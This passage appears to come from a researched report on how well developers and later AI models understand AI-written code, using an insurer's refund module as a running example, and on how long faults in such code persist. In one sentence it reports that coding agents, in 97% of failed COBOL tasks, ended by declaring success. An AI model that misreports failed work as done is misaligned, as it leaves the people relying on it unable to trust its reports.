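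*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) also found a clear loss. Its 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete answer. That half scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken afterwards without AI, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. But the quiz tested knowledge of the library, and a developer can understand a particular program without learning everything about the tools it uses.

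Two studies of changes to existing software found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a web application of 3,818 lines, first without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and then with it. The students passed an average of 4.2 of the 13 tests without Copilot and 7.2 with it. They scored 52% on questions about the code without Copilot and 48% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 21 people in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*. According to Oertel and colleagues, they found no major difference overall, but participants who let the AI direct their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to show that they understood the code and to apply what they had learned to another task.

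Some of the disagreement comes from what AI use is compared with. People who write a small program themselves know it very well, so they have a lot of understanding to lose by handing the writing to an AI. Qiao's students had less to lose because they were working in an application that somebody else had written. Even without AI, they could answer only about half of the questions after half an hour's work on it. An insurer's developer is usually in both situations, adding a new module to an old system.

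The two studies that found no clear loss also had only 15 and 21 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect. In the Copilot study, every student used the AI second, after half an hour in the same application. That familiarity may have raised their scores and hidden a loss, although tiredness could have lowered them.

None of these studies found that people who worked with AI understood the code better than people who worked without it, though their findings on lost understanding differ. They also show that a working program is weak evidence that its developer understands it. One of Qiao's students passed all 13 tests with Copilot but got 5 of the 15 points on the comprehension questions. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, novices using the agent produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well. An insurer that judges a developer by whether the refund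 module passes its tests could therefore be badly mistaken about who can explain the module.

### Habits that went with better understanding

People who used the same AI differed widely in how much they understood afterwards. Shen and Tamkin reviewed screen recordings of their participants and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Quiz score | Time taken |
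|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI check and fix the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

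The people in the last row, like those in the first, began by having the AI write the code. They then asked it questions until they understood the result, and took about four and a half minutes longer in total. Their 86% is the average of only two people, so the exact figure means little, but people in all three patterns that involved trying to understand the code or the library scored well above those in the other three.

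Typing the code seems to matter less than thinking about it. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between participants who retyped the AI's code and those who pasted it, although some practitioners in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues recommend that developers type in the agent's suggestions to build understanding "through muscle memory". Making mistakes may be more useful. Shen and Tamkin's participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and the researchers think that resolving errors was a large part of how people learned. Five participants in the planted-error experiment also said that their own earlier mistakes had shown them where to look.

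Looking at how a change fits into the program also seems to help, and reading what the AI says about the change is apparently no substitute. Qiao and colleagues split their students into higher and lower scorers on the comprehension questions. When using Copilot, the higher scorers went back to look at the code after writing some of it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers. The higher scorers were reading Copilot's responses for 8% of their time, and the lower scorers for 24%.

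Among the agent users studied by Balepur and colleagues, those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who accepted changes automatically. Users who restated the requirements in their own technical terms averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who pasted them in. Even those who accepted changes file by file scored lower on average than the students who had to write their own code.

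The researchers did not assign these habits at random. The students who reviewed file by file had also done better on a web programming quiz before the experiment, so skill could explain both their care and their understanding. It is still unclear whether less skilled developers would understand more if they copied the habits, though trying them takes little effort.

Practitioners have proposed turning the habits into a rule, which the review calls a comprehension gate. Nobody may merge a change into the main version of the program until they can explain it. One version has the agent quiz the developer and block the commit until the answers are good enough. Tavantzis and colleagues support such gates but warn companies not to use the scores to rate individual developers, because that would give them a reason to hide what they don't understand. Neither the review nor the experiments tested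 whether gates work.

At the insurer, a gate would have helped only if it tested whether the developer understood how the module handles the cancellation day. Otherwise, a developer could pass by truthfully explaining that the module divides the price by the days in the year and multiplies by the days left, without mentioning that day. Developers would be most likely to think of it if they had already worked through a few examples by hand, such as a customer who cancels on the first or last day.

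Shared conventions may also help developers understand code they haven't written or studied closely. In their survey and observations, Latif and colleagues found that understanding was associated with having written the code or with conventions the whole team shared, not with seniority. If the insurer had a rule that every product counts the cancellation day as a day of cover, any of its developers could explain the €264 within a minute. A convention like this also survives any one developer's departure, as long as the team keeps using it.

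### What developers remember later

All of these experiments tested understanding very soon after the work. The Trio experiment took about an hour, the Copilot study 110 minutes and the tic-tac-toe study about two hours, including the questions. None tested what developers remembered after weeks or months, and Balepur and colleagues and Qiao and colleagues call for research over longer periods. Oertel and colleagues cite older research by Krüger and others on how well developers remember their own systems over time, but that research relied largely on developers' own ratings and predates coding agents.

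The gap between how well developers understand hand-written code and AI-written code could shrink or grow with time. Much of participants' advantage with hand-written code in the planted-error experiment came from memory, and memories of details fade. After a few years, a developer might find their own code nearly as unfamiliar as an AI's. If so, a developer who wrote the refund module by hand in 2026 could help the auditor in 2036 little more than one who accepted it from an agent. But people who once worked out a design themselves may relearn it faster. An experiment could test this by bringing participants back after six months, but it would have to keep them from working on the same code in between.

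The tests also leave out most of what the auditor wants to know. They mainly cover what the code does, where an error is, or what would happen after a change. Judging whether somebody can account for a choice requires listening to their explanation. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes a method that does part of this by scoring what developers say after a task, using separate criteria for how they worked and how well they understand the solution. Writing code by hand doesn't guarantee a good account either, since a programmer can type `(end_date - cancel_date).days` without thinking about the cancellation day.

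If understanding fades, the developer's knowledge is most useful in the first few weeks, while they can still remember what they asked for and check it against the session transcript.

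## Why the code is as it is, and whether a later AI can work it out

Once the developer has forgotten the details, the insurer has only the code and whatever people wrote down. The code shows that a customer who cancels on 11 April gets €264, but not whether the insurer wanted that. A reader can't reliably tell from how a line looks whether someone chose it deliberately, made a mistake, or never thought about it.

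### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Margaret-Anne Storey saw this problem in an entrepreneurship course where student teams built software products over a semester. By week eight, one team had stalled because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code and shortcuts. When Storey went through the project with them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together. They had not written the reasons down either.

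In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (March 2026), Storey sorts such problems by where they lie. Technical debt lies in the code, as shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier. Cognitive debt lies in people, as gaps in their understanding of the system. Intent debt lies in the written record, as goals, constraints and reasons that are missing or out of date. One kind can cause another. Newcomers can't accurately understand a system whose purpose nobody recorded, and people who don't understand a system tend to damage its code.

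Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, since agents can tidy code and write tests, but expects the other two kinds of debt to grow. Human programmers used to leave traces of their thinking in the names they chose and the way they arranged a program. A variable called `unused_days` in the refund module would once have been a small clue to what its author had in mind. When an agent picks the name, the name may reflect only the wording of the prompt.

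Storey advises people to record their intent when they make a decision, because recovering it later is difficult and sometimes impossible. Technical debt is easier to fix later, since a team can clean up bad code years afterwards. Storey draws on teaching experience and other people's research and does not measure intent debt. She acknowledges that some practitioners disagree. They think it doesn't matter how a team got to where it is, and that people can reconstruct whatever they need to know.

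### The argument that later models make the loss harmless

The practitioners' view has become more persuasive as models have improved. An insurer in 2036 will presumably have AI that reads code far better than the developer who commissioned the module. It could read the whole billing system in minutes, run the module on a million made-up cancellations, trace the day count to the routine for monthly contracts, and explain all this to the auditor in plain language. A human author might have forgotten everything by then or never understood the module, so a lost transcript seems minor by comparison.

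Some companies are already counting on AI to deal with old code. The network equipment maker Cisco has given an engineer an unlimited AI budget to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026).

The argument depends on four claims. The code must survive in a form that somebody can run. A later model must work out accurately what it does. The code or other records must contain anything else the insurer needs to know. The model must be right nearly every time, or somebody must notice when it is wrong. The first claim is easy to grant for a module that is still paying refunds in 2036. The others need evidence, and much of that evidence comes from COBOL, because so many organisations want to stop using the language.

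### How accurately models explain old code

In *LegacyCodeBench*, Nikita and Thiyagarajan (2026) tested how well AI can document 200 real COBOL programs. They extracted claims about each program's behaviour from the AI's documentation and ran the original program to check them, which avoids having one AI model grade another. Kalmantic Labs, where both work, reports overall scores between 86% and 92%, which fell by at most 9% from the simplest programs to the most complex. The general-purpose models tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were already old at the time.

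Swimm, a company that sells its own tool for analysing COBOL, reported much worse results in TechChannel. It had Claude Code extract the business rules from two programs, of 4,692 and 18,835 lines, that calculate payments for Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. According to a summary on daily.dev, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, covered only 24% to 35% of the larger program's paragraphs (COBOL's named blocks of code). It missed 27.5% of the business rules, left out conditions such as the requirement that a quantity be above zero, and gave some wrong dollar amounts. Identical runs differed by up to 42%.

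Swimm had an obvious interest in this result, and its own tool got a perfect score. Users can also probably fix low coverage by having ordinary software list every paragraph and give each one to the model. The wrong dollar amounts are more worrying because they look exactly like right ones.

*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes an experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Other developers who later extended code written with AI help did not find it systematically harder to maintain. But the original developers had worked with ordinary professional care, and Alenezi suspects this matters more than whether they used AI.

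### Rewriting old programs

Translating a program into another language is a stricter test of understanding, since the new version has to do everything the old one did. Early results were poor. Factory, which sells coding agents, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 18.1% of the COBOL tasks in its benchmark of legacy languages. In 97% of failures, the agent ended by declaring success. Performance also depended on the size of the job. GPT-5.5 passed one small COBOL modernisation task in all five attempts recorded by Terminal-Bench.

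The amount of training data also matters. In *COBOL-Coder*, Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model specially on COBOL and tested it on 143 small problems. It translated 83.91% of them correctly from COBOL to Java, but only 34.93% from Java to COBOL, where general-purpose models scored close to zero. Java is far more common than COBOL in public code, so models learn to write it much better.

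Some translation mistakes are very hard to see. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a COBOL program that taxes incomes up to and including $191,950 at 24%. A translation that uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to" gives the same tax for almost everyone, but at exactly $191,950 it applies the next rate, 32%, and the tax jumps from $46,068 to $61,424. Counting a cancellation day the wrong way is a similar boundary mistake, but it affects every customer. In Blain's own test in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 failed on 54 of 94 COBOL programs. That overstates its errors, because Blain counted a translation as a failure whenever the checking software couldn't verify it.

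The most recent large comparison is Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026). Models rewrote 40 programs in another language, working offline from the source code. Ten were COBOL programs to be rewritten in Java, and each model rewrote the other 30 in four modern languages. Vals AI ran tests that the models had never seen, roughly 100 to 400 for each of those 30 programs. The table shows some of the results as of 29 October.

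| Model | Company | Hidden tests passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 69.8% | $46.40 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 68.2% | $57.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 67.7% | $44.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 65.1% | $6.51 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 45.6% | $0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 39.9% | $38.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026 preview) | Google | 17.3% | $1.61 |

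COBOL programs make up a quarter of the overall score, and the published averages imply that the leading model passed about 70% of the tests on those too. Google's best score rose from 17% to 68% in about eight months. But only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any program's tested behaviour exactly, in 6 of the 120 translations between modern languages. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, also reports that OpenAI's newest models handle COBOL much better than earlier ones, but considers preserving business logic and exact arithmetic the harder part.

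At this rate of improvement, we can't safely assume that models in 2036 will misread a refund module. Models can probably already work out what old code does in small modules, and they will be able to do so for much larger systems. The weak point of the argument is the claim that everything else the insurer needs to know can still be found.

### Inferring reasons from code

In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) tried to recover intent from the code of 10,764 software projects. They gave AI models a map of how each program's parts depend on one another, along with files such as the project's introduction for users. From these the models wrote three documents for each project, describing what its stakeholders wanted, its requirements and its architecture.

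An AI judge rated a sample of the documents from 1 to 5. The best of the three models averaged 4.31 for consistency and 4.14 for clarity, but only 3.02 for correctness. The researchers accept that nobody can recover what the original stakeholders intended, so the judge could check the statements of intent only against the project's files. A high rating therefore means that the AI described a plausible purpose, which may not be the original one.

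The researchers then had an agent rebuild 29 Python libraries, guided by some of the original tests. It passed 33.7% of the hidden tests when given only the statement of intent, and 35.8% when also given the recovered requirements and architecture, a difference that could be chance. The extra documents brought the program's division into modules closer to the original, from 0.54 to 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They captured some of the design but little of the detailed behaviour. However, the models that wrote the documents never saw the full source code, and the agent ran out of steps in 69% of its attempts. A stronger model with all the code would surely do better.

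Even a reader who understood the refund module perfectly couldn't tell from the code alone why it uses `(end_date - cancel_date).days`. The line could come from an instruction by the legal department, from the older routine, or from an agent's mistake after the developer had asked for the cancellation day to count as unused.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the difficulty exact. To compare a deliberate choice with an unnoticed default, the auditor would calculate

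$$\frac{P(\text{chosen}\mid\text{code})}{P(\text{unnoticed}\mid\text{code})}=\frac{P(\text{code}\mid\text{chosen})}{P(\text{code}\mid\text{unnoticed})}\times\frac{P(\text{chosen})}{P(\text{unnoticed})}$$

Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% chance that somebody chose to count the day as cover and an 80% chance that it was an unnoticed default. If somebody chose it, the agent would almost certainly have written this line. But subtracting one date from another is the obvious way to count days, so an agent without instructions might write the same line 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises the chance of a deliberate choice from 20% to 21%. A stronger model could estimate the 95% more precisely, but it couldn't make the line stronger evidence of a deliberate choice.

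Unusual code is much more informative. Suppose the module gave an extra day's refund to customers who cancelled before noon. An agent would hardly ever invent such a rule. If it did so once in 100 attempts, finding the rule in the code would raise the chance that it was deliberate from 20% to 96%. Later models should therefore recover intent fairly well where somebody asked for something unusual. They will do worst where a vague instruction left a gap and the agent filled it in the most ordinary way, often without anyone realizing that a decision was being made.

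### Evidence outside the code

If the reason isn't in the code, it may be in other records, which AI can also help search. In *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI*, Storck, Eisenreich and Wagner (2026) gave GPT-5.1 only the planning tickets from two projects at one company (89 and 193 tickets) and had it draw diagrams of each system's design. Three senior staff who knew the projects found the diagrams accurate and useful, but identified four elements that did not match the real systems. Three were in the tickets but had never been built, and the fourth was a cloud storage service that developers had built without a ticket.

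Comparing tickets, which record what people planned, with the code they built reveals decisions that neither source contains alone. The results depend on the quality of the tickets. In one project, the company had divided work on the server software between developers with different roles, and the diagram wrongly showed this as a division in the software. Both projects were less than a year old, and people who could correct the diagrams were still around, but the auditor in 2036 might have nobody to do that.

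For the refund module, some records would show whether €264 is the right amount. The policy terms leave "unused days" undefined, but another clause might state when cover ends. If cover lasts until midnight on the day of cancellation, the customer was covered on 11 April, and 264 days remain. Claims files could also help, because an insurer that paid for accidents on the afternoon of a cancellation day was treating that day as covered.

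Showing that somebody chose the figure requires evidence from around March 2026 that addresses the question, such as an email from the legal department, meeting minutes, or a leaflet with a worked example printed before the module existed. A test would count if a person worked out the expected €264 from the policy terms before the agent wrote the code. A staff manual from 2029 that gives the same figure would be much weaker evidence, since its author may have copied what the module did.

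The best version of the optimists' argument therefore relies on old records as well as old code. An AI that can read ten years of emails and tickets in an afternoon might find a decision that everyone at the insurer had forgotten, but only if somebody wrote it down and the company still has the file.

The history hardly matters for future refunds, because the insurer can decide in 2036 how to count the cancellation day, write it down and change one line if necessary. The practitioners who want to look only forward are right about those refunds, but their approach doesn't work for the 400,000 customers who have already cancelled. The auditor wants to know why the insurer paid them what it did, and a new decision can't explain that.

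### Keeping the specification and replacing the code

Some programmers would go further than adding notes to the code and treat the code as replaceable, with a specification as the lasting source. In specification-driven development, people specify what the software must do in a structured, machine-readable form, and an AI generates the code from it. When the requirements change, people edit the specification and the AI regenerates the code.

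Alenezi sets out the method formally. A specification *S* has four parts. The first covers what the program must do, including examples of correct results. The others are measurable quality limits such as response times, security and legal rules that allow no exceptions, and the permitted structure of the program. The generator is the AI, which may produce a different program each time. The validator *V* is a fixed set of automatic checks. The acceptable programs are all those that pass:

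$$A(S)=\{\,I : V(S,I)=\text{pass}\,\}$$

The generator produces a candidate program *I*, and the validator checks it. If a check fails, the generator receives the details and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the task goes to a person, who can revise the specification, split the task into smaller ones or write the code by hand.

Teams can apply the method more or less strictly. In a "spec-first" project, people write the specification before the code but may then edit the code directly, so the two can drift apart. A "spec-anchored" project keeps both and runs the checks whenever either changes. Under "spec-as-source", people may edit only the specification, because the next round of generation would overwrite any manual fix to the code.

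At the insurer, the specification might include the sentence "The day of cancellation counts as a day of cover", followed by the example of a €365 policy that refunds €264 if cancelled on 11 April. The auditor would then have a dated rule, and its Git history would show who added it. Any later model could also write code from the rule, so it does not depend on the original model. This is much better than saving old prompts, which may never have mentioned the cancellation day.

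But none of Alenezi's four parts is meant for recording reasons. A specification can state that the day counts as cover without explaining that the insurer pays claims for accidents on that day. The insurer could explain this in one more sentence. Storey recommends keeping such reasons in decision records, which are short notes on what a team decided, why, and which options it rejected.

Alenezi cites company studies that reported 73% fewer security defects when a specification included fixed security rules, and a 50% shorter time to market. These figures are about building software and don't show whether anybody could still explain it ten years later. Alenezi also accepts that for simple projects, a specification may not be worth the effort of writing and maintaining it.

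### What a specification leaves out

A specification can settle only the questions that somebody thought of. If the insurer's specification said "refund the customer in proportion to the unused days", a program that refunds €264 and one that refunds €265 would both pass every check. If the module were generated again in 2031, the refund could change from one amount to the other without anyone deciding to change it. Writing down every detail would prevent this, but a specification that complete would be about as long and as hard to understand as the code.

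The AI may also write the specification. If an agent drafts twenty pages and the developer approves them after a quick look, the sentence about the cancellation day is the model's guess written as a company rule. A gap would have been better for the auditor, because it doesn't look like a decision.

Another difficulty is that users come to depend on behaviour that no specification mentions. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It affected the team whose services stopped recognising one another's logins after an AI tool regenerated one of them. In a refund module, a change in rounding would be enough to cause a similar problem. For a €400 policy cancelled on 11 April, the exact refund is 400 × 264/365, or about €289.3151. Rounding to the nearest cent gives €289.32, rounding down gives €289.31, and rounding the daily price to €1.10 first gives €290.40.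 All three are proportional refunds in the ordinary sense, but the insurer's accounting software may have depended on the same one for years.

Regeneration can also bring new faults into code that has worked for years. In the experiment by Sas and colleagues, the agent rebuilt the same library three times from the same documents, and its scores typically varied by about 12 percentage points. The checks should catch many of these faults, but only in behaviour that the specification covers. For a module like this, the safest choice looks like the spec-anchored version, in which the insurer keeps the code that has been paying refunds, checks it against the specification, and replaces it only when there is a good reason.

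Stronger models will make regeneration more reliable, but they cannot determine what the insurer would have decided about a question it never considered. They could be more useful in March 2026, before the code goes into service. Alenezi suggests generating several independent versions of a program and comparing their behaviour. If seven versions pay €264 and three pay €265, the developer has found an undecided question while there is still someone to ask. An agent could also ask whether the cancellation day counts. Neither method is certain to work. The comparison shows no disagreement if all ten versions make the same ordinary choice.

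### Depending on a few companies' models

A company that relies on later models to understand its code will need one for every repair, on whatever terms the providers set. For now it can choose between several. The three best models in the Vals AI comparison came from different companies and scored within about two points of each other. GPT-6.1 Sol scored less than five points below the leader at about a seventh of the cost. Any of these models can read code and specifications, since they are text files, so changing provider should be fairly easy as long as the insurer's records aren't stored in one provider's system.

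An insurer that wanted to avoid all of these companies could run a model on its own machines. The three models that wrote the documents for Sas and colleagues have downloadable weights. The documents' mediocre marks for correctness suggest that the insurer might get less accurate work, although such models are improving too. To find out how dependent it is on one provider, the insurer could have a second model, from a different provider, make a small change to the refund module once a year using only what is in the repository.

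Changing provider doesn't help if all the models make the same mistakes. The models of 2036 will probably learn partly from code that earlier models wrote, including many routines that subtract one date from another. Three of them might label €264 as obviously correct because they learned to subtract dates the same way as the agent that wrote the module. The auditor could easily mistake this for three independent checks.

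## How long faults in AI-written code persist

If neither the developer nor a later model can explain AI-written code, the insurer has to hope that somebody notices its faults in ordinary use and repairs them. To see how often that happens, several research teams have followed AI-written code in public projects for months after developers accepted it. Some faults remained at the end, but the teams disagree about whether human-written code does any better.

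### Looking for the same issue months later

Liu and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records from January 2024 to March 2026 for commits that disclosed the use of AI through signs such as a bot's login name, an AI company's email address, or a line naming an AI tool as co-author. They kept projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of likes) and the five tools with the most commits: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. This gave them 302,579 commits in 6,299 projects. They checked 100 commits by hand and confirmed the AI tool in all 99 that they could still open.

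They then used static analysis, which searches code for known bad patterns without running it, to check each commit's changed files just before and just after the commit. They counted a problem as introduced by the AI if it appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, and as fixed by the AI if it appeared only in the earlier version.

Finally, they analysed the latest version of each project to see whether each introduced problem was still there. Line numbers shift as a file changes, so they searched for the same kind of warning with similar code around it. They also tracked renamed files.

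The tools reported 484,366 new issues in 9.1% of the commits. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to understand or change but don't necessarily make it wrong. The most common smell was code that catches every possible error, which can hide failures. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, mostly uses of undefined names. The remaining 4.7% were security issues, such as building a file path from unchecked input.

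The researchers could track 464,900 of the issues, and 22.7% of those were still in the latest version.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If issues disappeared at a steady rate, with 21.3% surviving each three-month period, about 1% would be left after nine months. The actual figure was 22.8%, so most of the issues that disappear probably do so early, and the rest tend to stay. This inference is rough because the age groups contain different commits from different projects. Affected commits also average 17.5 issues each, so a few very large commits could shift a whole group's survival rate.

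Individual faults varied a great deal in how long they lasted. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, an error handler that hid failures was fixed within hours. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting data from websites, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable and crashed whenever it ran, and a maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In another project, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in December 2024, and it was still there when the researchers looked.

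AI commits also cleaned up older code, removing 439,817 code smells and adding 432,748, a net reduction of 7,069. But they added more correctness and security issues than they removed, including about 1.5 security issues for every one removed. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents handle simple, repetitive cleanup well but struggle when a fix requires understanding how the whole program behaves.

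### What the 22.7% can support

An issue can disappear from code without anyone fixing it. Liu and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if they couldn't find it in the latest version, even if a developer had deleted the whole file or rewritten it from scratch. Suppose the insurer stopped selling yearly policies in 2028 and deleted the refund module. Every issue in the file would count as resolved, but customers who had received too little would still be owed money.

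The search could also miss an issue that was still in the code. The researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and their published error rates imply that 9 of the 54 they had classed as gone were still there, while 6 of the 45 they had classed as present were gone. If those rates held for all the tracked issues, about a third would have survived instead of 22.7%. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but it suggests the published figure is more likely too low than too high.

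The same check found a precision of 85.9%, which means that about one in seven reported issues was a false alarm. The researchers also give a recall of 100%, but this figure means very little as a measure of how many faults the tools caught, because the sample came only from issues the tools had already reported. It could not contain a fault that the tools had missed, and the refund module has that kind of fault. The line `(end_date - cancel_date).days` is tidy, valid code, and static analysis would not flag it whether the insurer owed €264 or €265.

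The sample is also limited to popular public projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and to commits that disclosed AI use, which many AI-assisted commits don't do. An insurer's private billing system could differ in all these respects.

The main limitation of the study by Liu and colleagues is that it has no human comparison. They left one out because they did not trust unmarked commits to be purely human work. Older research they cite found that smells in human-written code also last a long time. Their figures therefore show that faults in AI-written code can last, but not that they last longer than faults in human-written code.

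### Whole projects before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) did have a comparison group, though it compared whole projects instead of individual commits. The study matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, an AI code editor, between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects without one.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose static analysis warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the Cursor projects and from 100 to 115 in the others. Without Cursor, the first group would presumably have reached 115 too, so the researchers would attribute the rise from 115 to 150, about 30%, to Cursor.

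The real increase in warnings was also about 30%. Code complexity, a score for how hard the code's branches and loops are to follow, rose by about 42%. Both increases persisted, but the projects' extra speed disappeared after two months.

Much of this came from the projects having more code. When He and colleagues adjusted for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still about 9% higher. This is fairly reassuring about the quality of each line, but maintainers still have more faults to find, since twice as much code of the same quality contains about twice as many faults.

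The configuration file shows that somebody tried Cursor, but not how much anyone used it, and some of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, so they may have had little of the review and testing that large companies do.

Later studies suggest that the effect depends partly on the people using the tools. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that autonomous agents raised complexity and warnings even in projects that had already used AI editors, where they brought little extra speed. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that quality problems rose at first and then eased in projects with more developed AI practices, such as written instructions for agents kept in the repository, but mostly kept growing in projects with less developed practices. The first group did better despite adding more code, although its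 heaviest users of agents still accumulated duplicated code.

### Which code needs more repairs

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) compared AI-written and human-written code within the same 182 active projects. They followed the lines that developers and agents added between May 2025 and May 2026, and recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted each line and whether that commit fixed a bug, added a feature or did something else.

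At any given time after the commit, AI lines were about 11% more likely than human lines to change, but that difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 15% less likely to 45% more likely. The gap was clearer for commits that fixed bugs, closed security holes or undid earlier work, which changed AI lines at a 49% higher rate than human lines. Still, after 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of AI lines and 2.7% of human lines.

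Xia and Miller also examined six project characteristics that might explain why some projects had more trouble than others. AI lines changed more, relative to human lines, in projects that accepted more changes without review, by about 6% for every ten extra percentage points of unreviewed changes. That result was barely statistically significant, and the six characteristics explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

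Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, also found more repairs to AI-written code than to human-written code. They studied pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that others can review before merging, and looked for later pull requests that fixed them within 30 days. An AI model judged each possible fix, after the researchers had tested its judgments against people's. Of 2,012 AI pull requests, 3.68% were fixed within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for AI pull requests.

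For 69.6% of the fixes to AI pull requests, the AI tool that opened the fix had also made the original change. This shows only that projects kept using the same product, not that the agent remembered the earlier work.

### Results that favour AI-written code

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested the concern that AI-written code is disposable, meaning that developers accept it quickly and soon have to replace it. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. By then, later commits had changed 28.0% of the AI lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The lower rate for AI code came mainly from Copilot and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Devin's code survived about as well as human code. Bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed AI code and a similar 32.5% of those that changed human code.

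Unchanged lines may be good, or they may contain undiscovered faults. Reverts, which undo a change, are a more direct sign of trouble. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted reverts for 90 days after each merge. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, counted reverts of individual commits by three agents.

| Tool | Source | Reverts of AI changes | Reverts of human changes |
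|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Kraishan | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Kraishan | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Kraishan | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | Kraishan | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Kraishan | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Census | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | Census | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | Census | 1.38% | 1.03% |

In Kraishan's data, only the differences for Codex and Devin were statistically significant. The human rate there is roughly ten times the rates in the census, and the method may explain part of that. Kraishan looked for commits that had a revert-type message and touched the pull request's most-changed file, and some of them may have undone someone else's work on that file. Users also choose which tasks to give each agent, so a low rate may partly reflect easy tasks.

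Kraishan also found security smells in 2.9% of AI pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. AI-written code less often contained hard-coded passwords or keys. Xia and Miller, however, found that serious security warnings were 1.51 times as common per line in AI-written code. Kraishan searched for a short list of text patterns, while Xia and Miller used a general security scanner, so they may have counted different faults.

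The census also found that Claude Code made the last commit to a file before a human bug fix a third as often as its share of commits would predict. But this measure leaves out bugs that agents fixed. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to AI-written lines, so the census probably makes AI-written code look better than it is.

### Why the same code gives different answers

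Kraishan, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all used AIDev, a public collection of AI pull requests from late 2024 to mid-2025. They reached different conclusions about much the same population of code, so the choice of method must matter a good deal.

Results can depend on whether a study counts lines or pull requests. Rahman and colleagues give an example in which a project has 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, which nobody changes. Developers have then changed 91% of the human code if the study counts lines, but 1% if it counts pull requests. In *Will It Survive?*, the advantage of AI-written code was significant only when every pull request had equal weight.

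The same team then tested such choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysing their data in 88 ways that varied how they followed lines, what they counted as a change and how they estimated uncertainty. Code from tools that a developer supervises closely, mostly Copilot, generally stayed unchanged longer than human code. Devin's results depended on the method. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed its code changing sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. But lines in one project often change together in a single commit. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still showed a difference, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random.

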